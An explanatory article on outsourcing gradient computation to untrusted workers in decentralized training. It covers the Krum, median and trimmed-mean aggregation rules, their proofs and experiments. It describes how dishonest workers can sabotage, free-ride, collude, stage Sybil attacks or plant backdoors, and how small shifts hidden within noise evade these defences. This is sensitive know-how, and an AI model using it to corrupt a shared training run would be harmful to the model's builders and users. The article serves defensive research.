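# Outsourcing gradient computation to untrusted workers in decentralized machine learning

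## How training is handed to machines nobody controls

Decentralized training means training one machine-learning model on many computers that belong to different owners and communicate over the ordinary internet. The organiser has gradients, which take the most computation, calculated on machines it neither owns nor supervises, and uses the results to update the model. By 2026 the method had produced language models of up to 72 billion parameters. It appeals because people without a datacenter can take part, but it makes the model depend on gradients from strangers. Their machines may be faulty, and some of the strangers may prefer to collect payment without doing the work, or may want the model to fail.

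### What a gradient is, and why it is worth outsourcing

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training needs a measure of how badly the network performs on given data, and this measure is the loss. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone went up slightly. Training moves the parameters a small way against the gradient:

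w ← w − γg

Here w stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and γ for the step size.

A model with a single parameter w might predict y as w times x. If w is 1 and the only training example is x = 2 and y = 6, the prediction is 2, the squared error is 16, and its derivative with respect to w is 2(wx − y)x = −16. With a step size of γ = 0.1, the new w is 2.6 and the error drops to 0.64. If someone had reported the derivative as +16, w would have dropped to −0.6 and the error would have risen to 51.84.

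Real training sets are too large to process in full at every step, so stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, estimates the gradient from a random sample of the data, called a batch. The estimate is noisy but correct on average, and many noisy steps usually make more progress than a few exact ones for the same amount of computation.

Computing the gradient g takes nearly all the arithmetic in a training step. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make its prediction. Working backwards through the network to get the derivatives takes about four more, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI computing. In the 72-billion-parameter run, each participant's batch was 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about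 393,000 tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). At six operations per parameter per token, the gradient on such a batch takes about 2.4 million operations per parameter. The plain update that follows takes two, a multiplication and a subtraction.

The work is also easy to divide. The gradient over a batch is the average of the gradients over its examples, so a hundred workers can each process a hundredth of the batch, and the average of their results is the gradient one machine would have computed alone. The workers don't need to exchange anything while they compute.

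### One round of outsourced training

The coordinator collects the reports and updates the model. It may be a company's server or a smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain and has far too little computing power to calculate a gradient itself.

The coordinator begins each round by publishing the current parameters and giving each worker a batch of data, or a rule for drawing one. Each worker runs its batch through the model, computes the gradient, and returns it as a vector with one entry per parameter. The coordinator combines the vectors, in the simplest case by averaging them, and uses the result to update the parameters. The next round starts from the new parameters. Epoch AI counts about 235,000 such updates for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

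Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, write the report of worker i as the true gradient plus an error:

Yᵢ = ∇L(w) + Nᵢ

An honest worker's error Nᵢ is small, and its length is assumed never to exceed some bound Δ. A dishonest worker can choose any Nᵢ. The coordinator receives only the sum of the gradient and the error, and has no direct way to separate them. If it averages n reports, each error enters the update at 1/n of its size, however large it is. A bad update also affects later rounds, because training continues from the parameters it produced.

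### Variants

Some systems have no coordinator on the training path. Instead, the workers average their vectors among themselves, an operation known as all-reduce. In the common ring version, each of n workers cuts its vector into n pieces and passes pieces to its neighbour, which adds its own and passes the sums on. The completed sums then travel round the ring again until every worker has them all. In *Agora*, their account of training the 8-billion-parameter language model Pluralis-8B over the internet, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note that each worker's link carries roughly twice the volume of its vector. Workers don't have to trust a central machine, but there is also no coordinator that could inspect each report. A neighbour cannot readily tell who contributed what, because it receives mostly partial sums.

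Limited bandwidth also forces workers to communicate less often. A typical home connection uploads around 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculates that at this speed, a single exchange of gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each worker takes many training steps on its own copy of the model before sending an update. The update is a pseudo-gradient, the starting parameters minus the final ones. After one step of plain gradient descent, this equals γg, the learning rate times the gradient, while after several hundred steps it combines the effects of all of them. The coordinator or the workers jointly average the pseudo-gradients and use the result to update the shared model.

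In DiLoCo, nodes ran up to 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of nodes. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight cuts effective compute by a factor of 1.5, and extrapolates (naively, by its own description) to a factor of six at 10,000 nodes.

Most systems also compress the vector. Quantization stores each entry in fewer bits, and sparsification sends only some of the entries, usually the largest. Workers often keep what they left out and add it to a later report, a technique called error feedback. Compression greatly reduces traffic but complicates later checks. Anyone repeating the computation needs the current parameters, the batches from many local steps, and the remainder the worker carried over from earlier rounds.

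Systems also differ in how they divide the model. In data parallelism, each worker holds the whole model and processes different data, so it reports a complete gradient or pseudo-gradient that the coordinator can compare with the others. In pipeline parallelism, each worker holds only some of the layers. It passes its intermediate results (activations) to the holder of the next layers, and gradients flow back the other way. Consumer graphics cards can then help train a model too large for any one of them to hold, as with Pluralis-8B. Epoch AI notes that the method suits slow links better as models grow, because traffic between layers rises linearly with the model's width while computation rises with its square. Pipeline parallelism also changes what a bad worker can do, because a wrong activation becomes the next worker's input and every later stage computes correctly on corrupted numbers.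 Tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic inside a single layer, needs the fast links of a datacenter, and Avraham and colleagues leave it out of their internet system.

### Who the workers are

Volunteers are the oldest group. Folding@home, which simulates the movements of proteins on donated computers, showed how much hardware they can contribute. CrowdGPT, a small community project that released its first model architecture in 2026, is attempting the same for language models. Its model card, *Crowd-v1*, describes a network of 657,787,392 parameters that participants are to train together from random initial weights. The card also gives a figure of 502 million parameters. The layer dimensions it lists give the larger number, while the file sizes fit the smaller. The card includes a checksum for each file of starting weights so that participants can confirm they have the right files,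 but it contains no rule for checking what they send back.

Rented machines are a second source. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, outsiders could at first contribute only by renting Nvidia H100 processors through the company's platform. This cost around $20 an hour, according to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*. This arrangement gives the organiser some say over the hardware, but the owner of a rented machine still physically controls it.

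In the third arrangement, participants earn cryptocurrency tokens for contributions that the system accepts. Covenant-72B was trained this way over Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for computing work. The training was also permissionless, meaning that anyone who ran the software could join without having their identity approved. In practice, the hardware limited who could take part, since the organisers expected each participant to supply at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. Payment attracts far better machines than volunteering does, but it also gives people a reason to cheat even if they don't want to harm the model.

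Decentralized training resembles federated learning, in which phones, hospitals or banks train a shared model without handing over their records, and the two fields share many defences. But the data in federated learning is private. No outsider can recompute a hospital's gradient, because nobody else may see its patients' files, and two honest hospitals may send very different gradients because their patients differ. Some federated systems also encrypt the individual updates so that the server can recover only their sum. Decentralized training of language models mostly uses public text. Pluralis-8B was trained on FineWeb-Edu and Covenant-72B mainly on DCLM, both open collections of web pages. Anyone with a suitable machine can therefore, in principle, repeat a worker's computation if they have the parameters, the batch and the program.

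### What a bad worker may want, know and coordinate

Researchers call a worker *Byzantine* if it may send anything, for whatever reason. Theorists favour the term because a defence that holds against Byzantine workers also holds against every milder kind. However, the term covers parties with quite different aims.

A saboteur wants training to fail or at least slow down, and benefits from making the error as large as the defences allow. A free-rider wants the reward for a gradient without doing the work of computing it. It may copy another worker's report, resend an old one, process only a tenth of its batch, or return plausible noise. Any harm to the model is a side effect that the free-rider would rather avoid, since nobody is paid if the run collapses. An attacker who wants to steer the model needs it to turn out well. This attacker might add a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when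 a chosen trigger is present, which the loss on ordinary data may not reveal.

A worker can also do harm unintentionally. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 processors in its own datacenter, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them caused by faults in processors or memory, as Avraham and colleagues recount. Those faults were noticeable because they stopped the job. If a memory error alters only a few numbers, the job can keep running and the worker sends out a wrong gradient. Home machines can also fail in other ways. For example, a node may drop out, return, and correctly compute a gradient for parameters that the other nodes stopped using some time ago.

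Most defences rely on comparing workers, so which ones can work depends on the fraction δ = f/n, where f of the n workers are dishonest. Many need an honest majority (δ < 1/2). This assumption is hard to justify in a permissionless system, because a single party can pose as many workers (a Sybil attack). Against 100 honest participants, it needs only 101 accounts to hold a majority, and it can run them on fewer machines if it can copy one report under all the names. The remedy is to require the organiser's approval, a deposit, or proof of real work for each identity. Requiring approval ends permissionless entry, while deposits and proof of work favour whoever has the most money.

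Attackers also differ in how much they know. A machine that is merely faulty has no information about the other workers' reports, while the best-informed attacker reads all the honest reports before sending its own and can fit its error to the spread among them. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues assume a middle case in which dishonest workers know the true gradient exactly but not the small random errors that the honest workers will make. Access to others' work also helps free-riders. In Covenant-72B, participants uploaded their pseudo-gradients to storage that all the others could find, so the organisers had to plan for copying.

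Dishonest workers can do more damage if they collude. If f workers each add an error of length s in independent random directions, the errors largely cancel, and the average of n reports shifts by about s√f/n. If they agree on one direction, the average shifts by sf/n, which is ten times as far for a hundred attackers. Colluders can also defeat a duplication check, in which the coordinator gives the same batch to two workers chosen at random and accepts the result if they agree. If a fraction δ of the workers collude, both workers chosen will be colluders with probability of about δ², and they will return the same false result. When half of the workers collude, this happens about one time in four.

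### Why a returned gradient is hard to check

Some computations are hard to do but easy to verify. A Bitcoin miner tries enormous numbers of inputs to find one with a suitable hash, and anyone can check the result by computing one hash. There is no such shortcut for a gradient, which is a list of billions of numbers, and the obvious way to check it is to compute it again.

Even then the two lists will seldom match. If each worker draws its own batch, honest gradients differ because the data differ, and a strange-looking vector may only reflect strange text. A coordinator can remove this difference by fixing the batch and any other random choices in advance. Hardware also makes gradients differ. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when worked from left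 to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but it gives 1 if the subtraction comes first. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different processor models split them differently. Two honest machines with the same parameters, batch and program can therefore return slightly different gradients, and the gap may grow over several hundred local steps. A checksum like the one CrowdGPT publishes for its starting weights changes completely if a single bit does, so it is useless for comparing these results.

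If honest errors have length up to Δ, two honest reports can differ by as much as 2Δ, so the coordinator must tolerate differences of that size to avoid rejecting good work. In every round, a dishonest worker can then add an error within this tolerance, where it looks like rounding or sampling noise.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation that checking requires. To recompute every report, the coordinator would need as much trusted computing power as all its workers combined, enough to train the model alone. It can instead check a random sample. Recomputing one report in a hundred adds only one per cent to the total computation, but a worker that cheats once has a 99 per cent chance of going undetected, and one that cheats every round has an even chance of lasting about 69 rounds. Whether this deters cheating depends on what a worker loses when caught. If new accounts are free, it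 loses very little, and the sampling rate hardly matters.

### How large decentralized training has become

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), about a thousandth of what the largest models at the time had used. Decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold in scale since 2020, or about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

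Epoch AI judged that bandwidth-saving techniques left room for much larger decentralized training runs, and that the main constraint would be finding hardware owners willing to join. At its peak, Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days, which is in the class of GPT-4. Bitcoin miners have equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware would allow about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these two comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that decentralized training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, enough to sustain their fast growth for three to six years. It also concluded that they would probably not reach the frontier this decade.

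Models trained this way have grown in the year since then, but the gap has not closed. Covenant-72B, finished in March 2026 and at that date the largest run of its kind, used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. By the same rule, INTELLECT-1, which finished in late 2024, used 6 × 10²². Compute therefore rose eightfold in roughly sixteen months, which is closer to fivefold a year than to twentyfold, although two runs are too few to establish a trend. Jack Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, compared Covenant-72B's quality to that of a standard model from 2023 or 2024. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run with a known size, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, again a thousand times more than the largest decentralized run. Developers of newer frontier models seldom publish such figures, so the true gap is probably larger.

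By April 2026, the network behind Covenant-72B had lost the company that built the model and was preparing a much larger run, with a trillion parameters, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Other teams are trying to cut costs. At a Bittensor conference in September 2026, the team Chutes announced an 8-billion-parameter run on gaming cards for a reported $6,500, according to a press release, BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). It is hard to judge how impressive that is without the number of training tokens.

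Epoch AI's forecast focuses on bandwidth and hardware. Epoch AI lists trust among the additional difficulties of training over the internet and expects that it won't prevent training at scale, but its evidence concerns unreliable devices, not dishonest participants. The growth record doesn't settle the matter either, because two of the three largest runs in the estimate, INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience 40B, admitted only participants whom the organisers had approved, as Lidin and colleagues point out. Those runs showed that distant machines can train a model together, but they provide little evidence about whether training would work if some participants tried to sabotage it.

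## Krum and the failure of averaging

If a coordinator averages the gradients its workers report, a single malicious worker can ruin the training run, however many honest workers take part. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* and proposed a replacement for the average called Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.

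The paper assumes that the dishonest workers know the coordinator's rule, read all the honest reports before sending their own, and collude. Each honest worker draws a random batch from the same data, so the honest reports scatter around the true gradient. The coordinator is reliable and treats a missing report as a vector of zeros.

### Why one worker can control an average

An average is a linear combination, meaning that the coordinator multiplies each report Vᵢ by a fixed weight λᵢ and adds up the results. In a plain average every weight is 1/n. Suppose worker n is dishonest and wants the result to be some vector U. It sends

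Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

When the coordinator multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, the honest reports cancel, leaving only U. This holds for any nonzero weights and any U, so no linear combination tolerates even one Byzantine worker.

For example, suppose nine workers send 1. The tenth can make the average −1 by sending 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19. The sum is then −10, so the model moves the correct distance in the opposite direction.

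Giving the tenth worker a smaller weight doesn't help, because that worker can send a larger number to compensate. A weight of zero would help, but the coordinator would have to know which worker is dishonest. An attacker that cannot read the other reports can't set the average exactly, but it can still pull the average far from the honest values. If it sends −1,000, the average is about −99.

The coordinator could also shorten any report that exceeds a maximum length. This rule isn't linear, so the proof doesn't apply to it. With a maximum of 1, the tenth worker could only lower the average from 1 to 0.8. Centered clipping later refined this idea.

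### What a wrong gradient does to training

Let g be the true gradient at the current parameters w, and b the error in the gradient that the coordinator ends up using. The step is then −γ(g + b). Assume that the gradient changes at a bounded rate L, so that moving the parameters by a distance s changes the gradient by at most Ls. The loss after any step s then satisfies

loss(w + s) ≤ loss(w) + g·s + (L/2)‖s‖²

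where g·s is the dot product and ‖s‖ the length of s. Now put in the actual step and let γ be at most 1/L, so that Lγ² is at most γ:

new loss ≤ old loss − γ g·(g + b) + (γ/2)‖g + b‖²

Multiplying out both terms makes the g·b parts cancel, which leaves

new loss ≤ old loss − (γ/2)‖g‖² + (γ/2)‖b‖²

The loss is therefore certain to fall whenever the error is shorter than the true gradient. A longer error may raise it.

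For example, the loss w²/2 has gradient w and L = 1. Starting from w = 10 with a step size of 0.1, an honest step leads to w = 9 and a loss of 40.5. An error of −0.1 in the gradient leads instead to w = 9.01 and a loss of 40.59. Small errors like this do little harm early in training, when gradients are large.

If the same error recurs in every round, however, w settles at 0.1 instead of 0. At that point the gradient is 0.1, the error is −0.1, and the two cancel. Training stalls where the gradient has shrunk to the size of the error, and a smaller step size only delays this. Ordinary sampling noise is less damaging because its direction changes from round to round, so it largely averages out when the steps are small.

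Large errors make training diverge. If an attacker can turn the combined gradient from w into −2w in every round, each step multiplies w by 1.2 and increases the loss by 44 per cent.

Adding up the inequality over T rounds gives a statement about the whole run:

average of ‖g‖² ≤ 2(starting loss − lowest possible loss)/(γT) + average of ‖b‖²

The first term on the right shrinks as training continues, but the second does not. A defence therefore has to keep b small, which it can do without identifying the dishonest workers. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) explains that analyses of robust training now typically require only that the combined result stay within a bounded distance of the honest workers' average. However, a small gradient shows only that the loss is nearly flat at that point, which does not prove that the model is good.

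### Medians and trimmed means

Suppose five workers report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −19, and the last is dishonest. The four honest reports average 1.075, while all five average −2.94.

The coordinator computes the coordinate-wise median by sorting the workers' numbers for each parameter and keeping the middle one. Here the median is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the dishonest worker had sent minus 19 million. As long as most workers are honest, the median lies within the range of the honest workers' numbers.

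The trimmed mean discards the τ largest and τ smallest numbers for each parameter and averages the rest. With τ = 1 it drops −19 and 1.3, and the result is again 1.0. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) states that the guarantee requires τ to be at least f, so the coordinator needs some idea of how many workers are dishonest.

Treating each parameter separately causes problems when there are many of them. Three honest workers might send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average is a third in every position, but their coordinate-wise median is zero everywhere, so the update would leave the model unchanged. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes a related weakness, in which an attacker's vector is small in every coordinate but large overall. For example, an error of 0.01 in each of a billion parameters has a length of about 316.

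The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, each treated as a single point. The ordinary average minimises the total *squared* distance, so a report pulls harder the further away it is. Without the squares, every report pulls equally hard at any distance, and a remote minority cannot outweigh the majority. For the three vectors above, the geometric median is a third in every position, the same as the average. For the five single numbers, it is the ordinary median, 1.0. No general formula gives the geometric median exactly, so the coordinator has to approximate it by repeated refinement.

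### How Krum chooses a report

Krum returns one of the reports unchanged. Choosing the report with the smallest total squared distance to all the others would work against one dishonest worker but fail against two. Suppose a sixth worker joins the five above and colludes with the sender of −19. It sends −2.94, the average of the other five reports, which is then also the average of all six. The average of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them, so the coordinator selects −2.94. By making the −19 more extreme, the pair can move the selected report as far as they like.

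The coordinator could defeat the dishonest workers by examining every possible group of n − f reports and trusting the most tightly clustered one. But with n = 100 workers, f = 33 of them dishonest, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ such groups, which is too many to check.

Krum gets a similar effect cheaply. The coordinator gives each report a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and selects the report with the lowest score. With five workers and f = 1, only the two nearest neighbours count:

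| Report | Two nearest reports | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 (1.3 ties with 0.9) | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| −19 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 396.01 + 400 | 796.01 |

The coordinator chooses the report of 1.0. A distant report can no longer help an accomplice, because it is not among the near neighbours of any honest report and so does not affect the honest reports' scores. A subtler attacker could still succeed: if the fifth worker had sent 0.95, its score would have been 0.005 and the coordinator would have chosen it. That error is small and matters mainly if it recurs round after round.

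Blanchard and colleagues proved their result for n > 2f + 2, so Krum can tolerate one dishonest worker out of five, eight out of 20, or 48 out of 100. This condition guarantees that at least one of the n − f − 2 neighbours used to score each report is honest, because at most f of them are dishonest and at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. A dishonest report can win only if its score is no higher than that of every honest report, so it must lie fairly close to at least one honest report.

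The attackers' ability to distort the honest reports' scores is also limited. Each honest report's score leaves out f + 1 of the other reports. At most f reports are dishonest, so at least one of those left out is honest, and it is at least as far away as any dishonest report the score includes.

At least one of the f + 1 omitted reports comes from an honest worker, because only f workers are dishonest. The distances between honest reports therefore limit how far off the winning report can be.

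### Why honest workers must be the majority

No rule of this kind can tolerate half or more of the workers being dishonest, and Krum comes close to that limit. Suppose half the workers send −1 and the other half send +1. If the first half is honest, the right answer is −1, and if the second half is honest, it is +1. The coordinator receives the same list in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong by at least 1 in at least one of them. Replacing 1 with a larger number can make the error as large as one likes. If more than half of the workers are dishonest, the extra ones can behave honestly and produce the same list. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) and *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) both prove the limit with this kind of example.

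The argument applies to any rule that uses only the reports. To tolerate a dishonest majority, the coordinator needs more than the reports, such as its own check on the work or, as in VISTA, a reward that dishonest workers don't want to lose.

Some error is unavoidable even when most workers are honest. Suppose eight workers out of ten send 0 and two send 1. If the two who send 1 are dishonest, the honest workers' average is 0. If they are honest and two of the workers who send 0 are dishonest, the honest workers' average is 2/8, or 0.25. An aggregation rule receives the same ten values in both cases, so it cannot be right in both. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) uses this construction to prove a minimum error for every rule.

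*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule's error by dividing the squared distance between its result and the honest average by the variance of the honest reports. For every rule, the worst-case ratio is at least f/(n − 2f), where n is the number of workers and f is the number who are dishonest. With 100 workers, this minimum is 0.125 for ten dishonest workers, 0.97 for 33, and 24.5 for 49, so protection weakens well before the attackers reach half.

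### What Krum guarantees, and at what cost

The 2017 theorem promises that Krum's result will, on average, point less than a right angle away from the true gradient. This holds only if the true gradient is long enough compared with the sampling error in an honest report. It must be more than c times the typical length of that error, where

c² = 2(n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2))

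For 20 workers, six of them dishonest, c is about 14. Larger batches help slowly because the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. If an honest worker's error had the same magnitude as the gradient, the worker would need a batch about 200 times larger to meet the condition.

The condition also becomes harder to meet as training proceeds, because the gradient shrinks near a flat region while the sampling error may not. Dishonest workers can then hide their errors in the noise. Blanchard and colleagues interpret their convergence result to mean that the parameters reach a region where the loss is "almost flat", which is the stall that the descent inequality predicts.

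Krum also gives a noisier gradient estimate than averaging does, even when nobody attacks, because it uses one report and discards the rest. Averaging 20 honest reports would reduce the typical sampling error by a factor of about 4.5. Multi-Krum recovers most of this benefit by averaging the m reports with the lowest scores. It is the same as Krum when m = 1 and the same as the plain average when m = n.

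For 100 workers, ten of them dishonest, Bareilles and colleagues' formulas put the worst-case value of their ratio between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with m = n − f. Their version of the score counts one more neighbour than the original, and their guarantee holds whenever n > 2f. They describe their work as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but *Supplementary proofs*, a technical report on the AggregaThor training system, had already proved that Multi-Krum converges and has a weaker form of resilience.

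Krum needs little arithmetic compared with computing a gradient. It compares every pair of reports, so the number of operations grows as n²d, where d is the number of parameters. A hundred workers make 4,950 pairs, and each pair needs about three operations per parameter: a subtraction, a squaring and an addition. That is roughly 15,000 operations per parameter, compared with the 2.4 million per parameter that a participant in Covenant-72B needed to compute the gradient of one batch.

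Collecting the reports is harder. At two bytes per number, 100 uncompressed reports for a 72-billion-parameter model total 14.4 terabytes per round. *PoCQ* (2026) points out that Krum, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median all require one party with access to every update, and that the first two also require knowing the number of attackers. In a network that averages by all-reduce, no party has access to every update.

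### The original experiments

*Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2020), a patent application filed in 2017, reports tests of Krum. In the first experiment, 20 workers trained a small neural network with two hidden layers to recognise spam, each computing gradients on batches of three emails. A third of the workers were dishonest and sent random numbers with a standard deviation of 200. Averaging leaves noise of about 25 in every coordinate of the gradient, and training with averaging did not converge. Krum performed about as well as it did without attackers. When all the workers were honest, though, averaging learned faster than Krum.

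In the second, more deliberate attack, the dishonest workers, who made up 45 per cent of the total, computed an accurate gradient from the whole dataset, reversed it and scaled it up greatly. The tasks were spam filtering and recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. After 500 rounds, Krum under attack was as accurate as averaging without attackers once the batch size reached 20. A small convolutional network, a type suited to images, gave a similar result.

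The theorem may not cover these runs. If they also used 20 workers, nine were dishonest, so 2f + 2 equals 20 and the condition n > 2f + 2 fails. Krum's success would then show only that it withstood this particular attack. A very large reversed gradient is also easy to reject with a rule that discards reports far from the others.

Multi-Krum did best of the rules the researchers compared. With m = n − f and a third of the workers dishonest, it learned to filter spam as efficiently as averaging did without attackers. Another variant used the plain average with probability 1/t in round t and Krum otherwise, to learn faster at the start. It withstood the random-number attack about as well as Krum. Over 500 rounds, however, it would use the plain average about seven times, and the impossibility proof shows that a well-informed attacker could move the parameters anywhere in any of those rounds.

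NIPS accepted the work in 2017, but its referees doubted that the tests showed much about real distributed training. Their reports, published as NIPS's *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), point out that the spam dataset had 4,601 examples and MNIST 60,000, few enough for one machine. One referee calculated that 500 rounds with batches of 100 cover only 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST. That count is right for Krum, which uses one worker's batch per round, but too low for averaging, which uses every worker's. The same referee asked how anyone choosing m = n − f would know f.

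Another referee voted against the paper. Krum lagged far behind averaging when nobody attacked, and the referee could not think of a case where someone would need distributed training and also expect a third of the machines to be malicious. The second objection was reasonable for a company training on its own cluster, but it is weaker for permissionless training, where one party can register many accounts.

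### Later tests and large models

Practitioners now tend to prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, according to Bareilles and colleagues, who cite several comparisons in which it was both more robust and faster. But *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) found that two rules approximating the geometric median were more accurate than either Krum or Multi-Krum in tests on a small network where attackers reversed the signs of their gradients.

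The same paper proves that Krum and Multi-Krum can be arbitrarily poor approximations of the geometric median, while its own two rules stay within factors of 2 and about 3.16. This is compatible with the bounds of Bareilles and colleagues, because those bounds are on the distance from the honest average, scaled by the spread of the honest reports.

There is much less evidence from large models. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (October 2026) tested a new defence on language models of about 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters, the larger of which is a sixtieth of the size of Covenant-72B. Both models were already pretrained, the task was to sort texts by topic, and the experiments ran on a single workstation with one graphics processor. Such tests can compare defences, but they reveal little about pretraining a model of 70 billion parameters among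 strangers over several months.

Krum may also work less well at that scale. The 2017 proof assumes that honest reports are independent estimates of the same gradient. A pseudo-gradient combines hundreds of local steps, during which each worker's copy of the model drifts towards that worker's data, so honest reports may differ in ways that the proof does not cover. *SpectralKrum* lists sensitivity to this kind of spread among Krum's weaknesses.

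Compression can also interfere with the median. If each worker sends only the largest one per cent of its gradient entries, and the workers select different entries, most reports contain a zero at any given position. The coordinate-wise median is then zero almost everywhere, and training barely changes the model even if every worker is honest.

Pipeline parallelism creates a more basic problem, because Krum needs several reports on the same parameters. Workers that hold different layers return gradients for different parameters, which the coordinator cannot meaningfully compare. A NIPS referee raised a similar objection in 2017, noting that large networks would require dividing the model itself among machines. A system like Pluralis-8B could apply Krum only among workers that hold copies of the same layers, and each of those smaller groups would then need an honest majority.

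## Small persistent errors that robust aggregation misses

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean limit how far a dishonest minority can move a single update. But training takes thousands of updates, and none of these rules stops a small error from recurring in the same direction every time. In 2019 two groups of researchers showed that such errors can ruin a model even when no single report looks unusual. In response, *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi) proposes a defence that averages each worker's reports over time.

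### How an error hides in the noise

Suppose sampling noise makes each entry of an honest report vary around its mean with standard deviation σ. A shift of σ in one entry would then not stand out, because about 16 per cent of honest workers report a value even further from the mean in the same direction.

Measuring the distance between whole vectors doesn't reveal a small error repeated in every entry. If each of the d entries has standard deviation σ, the squared deviations in an honest report add up to about dσ², so the report typically lies about σ√d from the mean. With a million parameters that is 1,000σ, and if the entries vary independently, almost every honest report lies between 998σ and 1,002σ away. A report that equals the mean plus σ in every entry lies exactly 1,000σ away.

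Krum compares reports with one another. Two honest reports are about 1,414σ apart, because both contain noise. The shifted report contains the shift but no noise, so it is also about 1,414σ from a typical honest report. With a smaller shift, it would be closer to the honest reports than they are to each other. If colluders all send the same vector, the distance between their reports is zero, which lowers their Krum scores further. Krum may therefore select a dishonest report over every honest one.

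Over many rounds, the shift moves a parameter further than the noise does. If the coordinator uses one report per round, as Krum does, the noise moves the parameter by only about γσ√T after T rounds, because the noise keeps changing direction. A constant shift of σ moves it by γσT. After 10,000 rounds, the noise has moved the parameter by about 100γσ and the shift has moved it by 10,000γσ. Even a shift of 0.1σ overtakes the noise after about 100 rounds.

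This arithmetic leaves out the gradient, which counteracts the shift until the two cancel and training stalls. The long-run damage therefore depends on how large a shift the attackers can hide, and they can hide a larger one when honest workers' reports are noisier.

Privacy measures can make this worse. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta et al., 2021) examines workers that add random noise to their gradients so that the coordinator cannot infer their private data. To keep the usual guarantees for robust rules, either the batch size then has to grow in proportion to √d, where d is the number of model parameters, or the tolerable share of dishonest workers has to shrink as d grows. For a model with 72 billion parameters, √d is about 268,000.

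### What small shifts did to image classifiers

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, trained two image classifiers on 51 workers. Without an attack, the smaller one, with about 80,000 parameters, recognised MNIST digits with 96.1 per cent accuracy, and the larger one, with about a million parameters, reached 59.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

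Baruch and colleagues first shifted every worker's report to find out how large an error would matter. A shift of half a standard deviation cut the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 28.4 per cent, and a full standard deviation cut it to 20.9 per cent. On MNIST, the same shifts cut it to 89.0 and 82.4 per cent. They attribute the difference to honest workers disagreeing more on harder images, which makes a standard deviation a larger error.

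In the main CIFAR-10 test, a fifth of the workers were dishonest and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The researchers tested averaging, Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to shortlist reports, then takes a trimmed mean of the shortlist.

| Rule | Accuracy lost | Accuracy remaining (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
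| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The losses must be percentages of the original accuracy, since a model that starts at 59.6 per cent cannot lose 66 percentage points. Read this way, Krum's result is almost the same as when every worker shifted its report, as one would expect if Krum selected a dishonest report in nearly every round.

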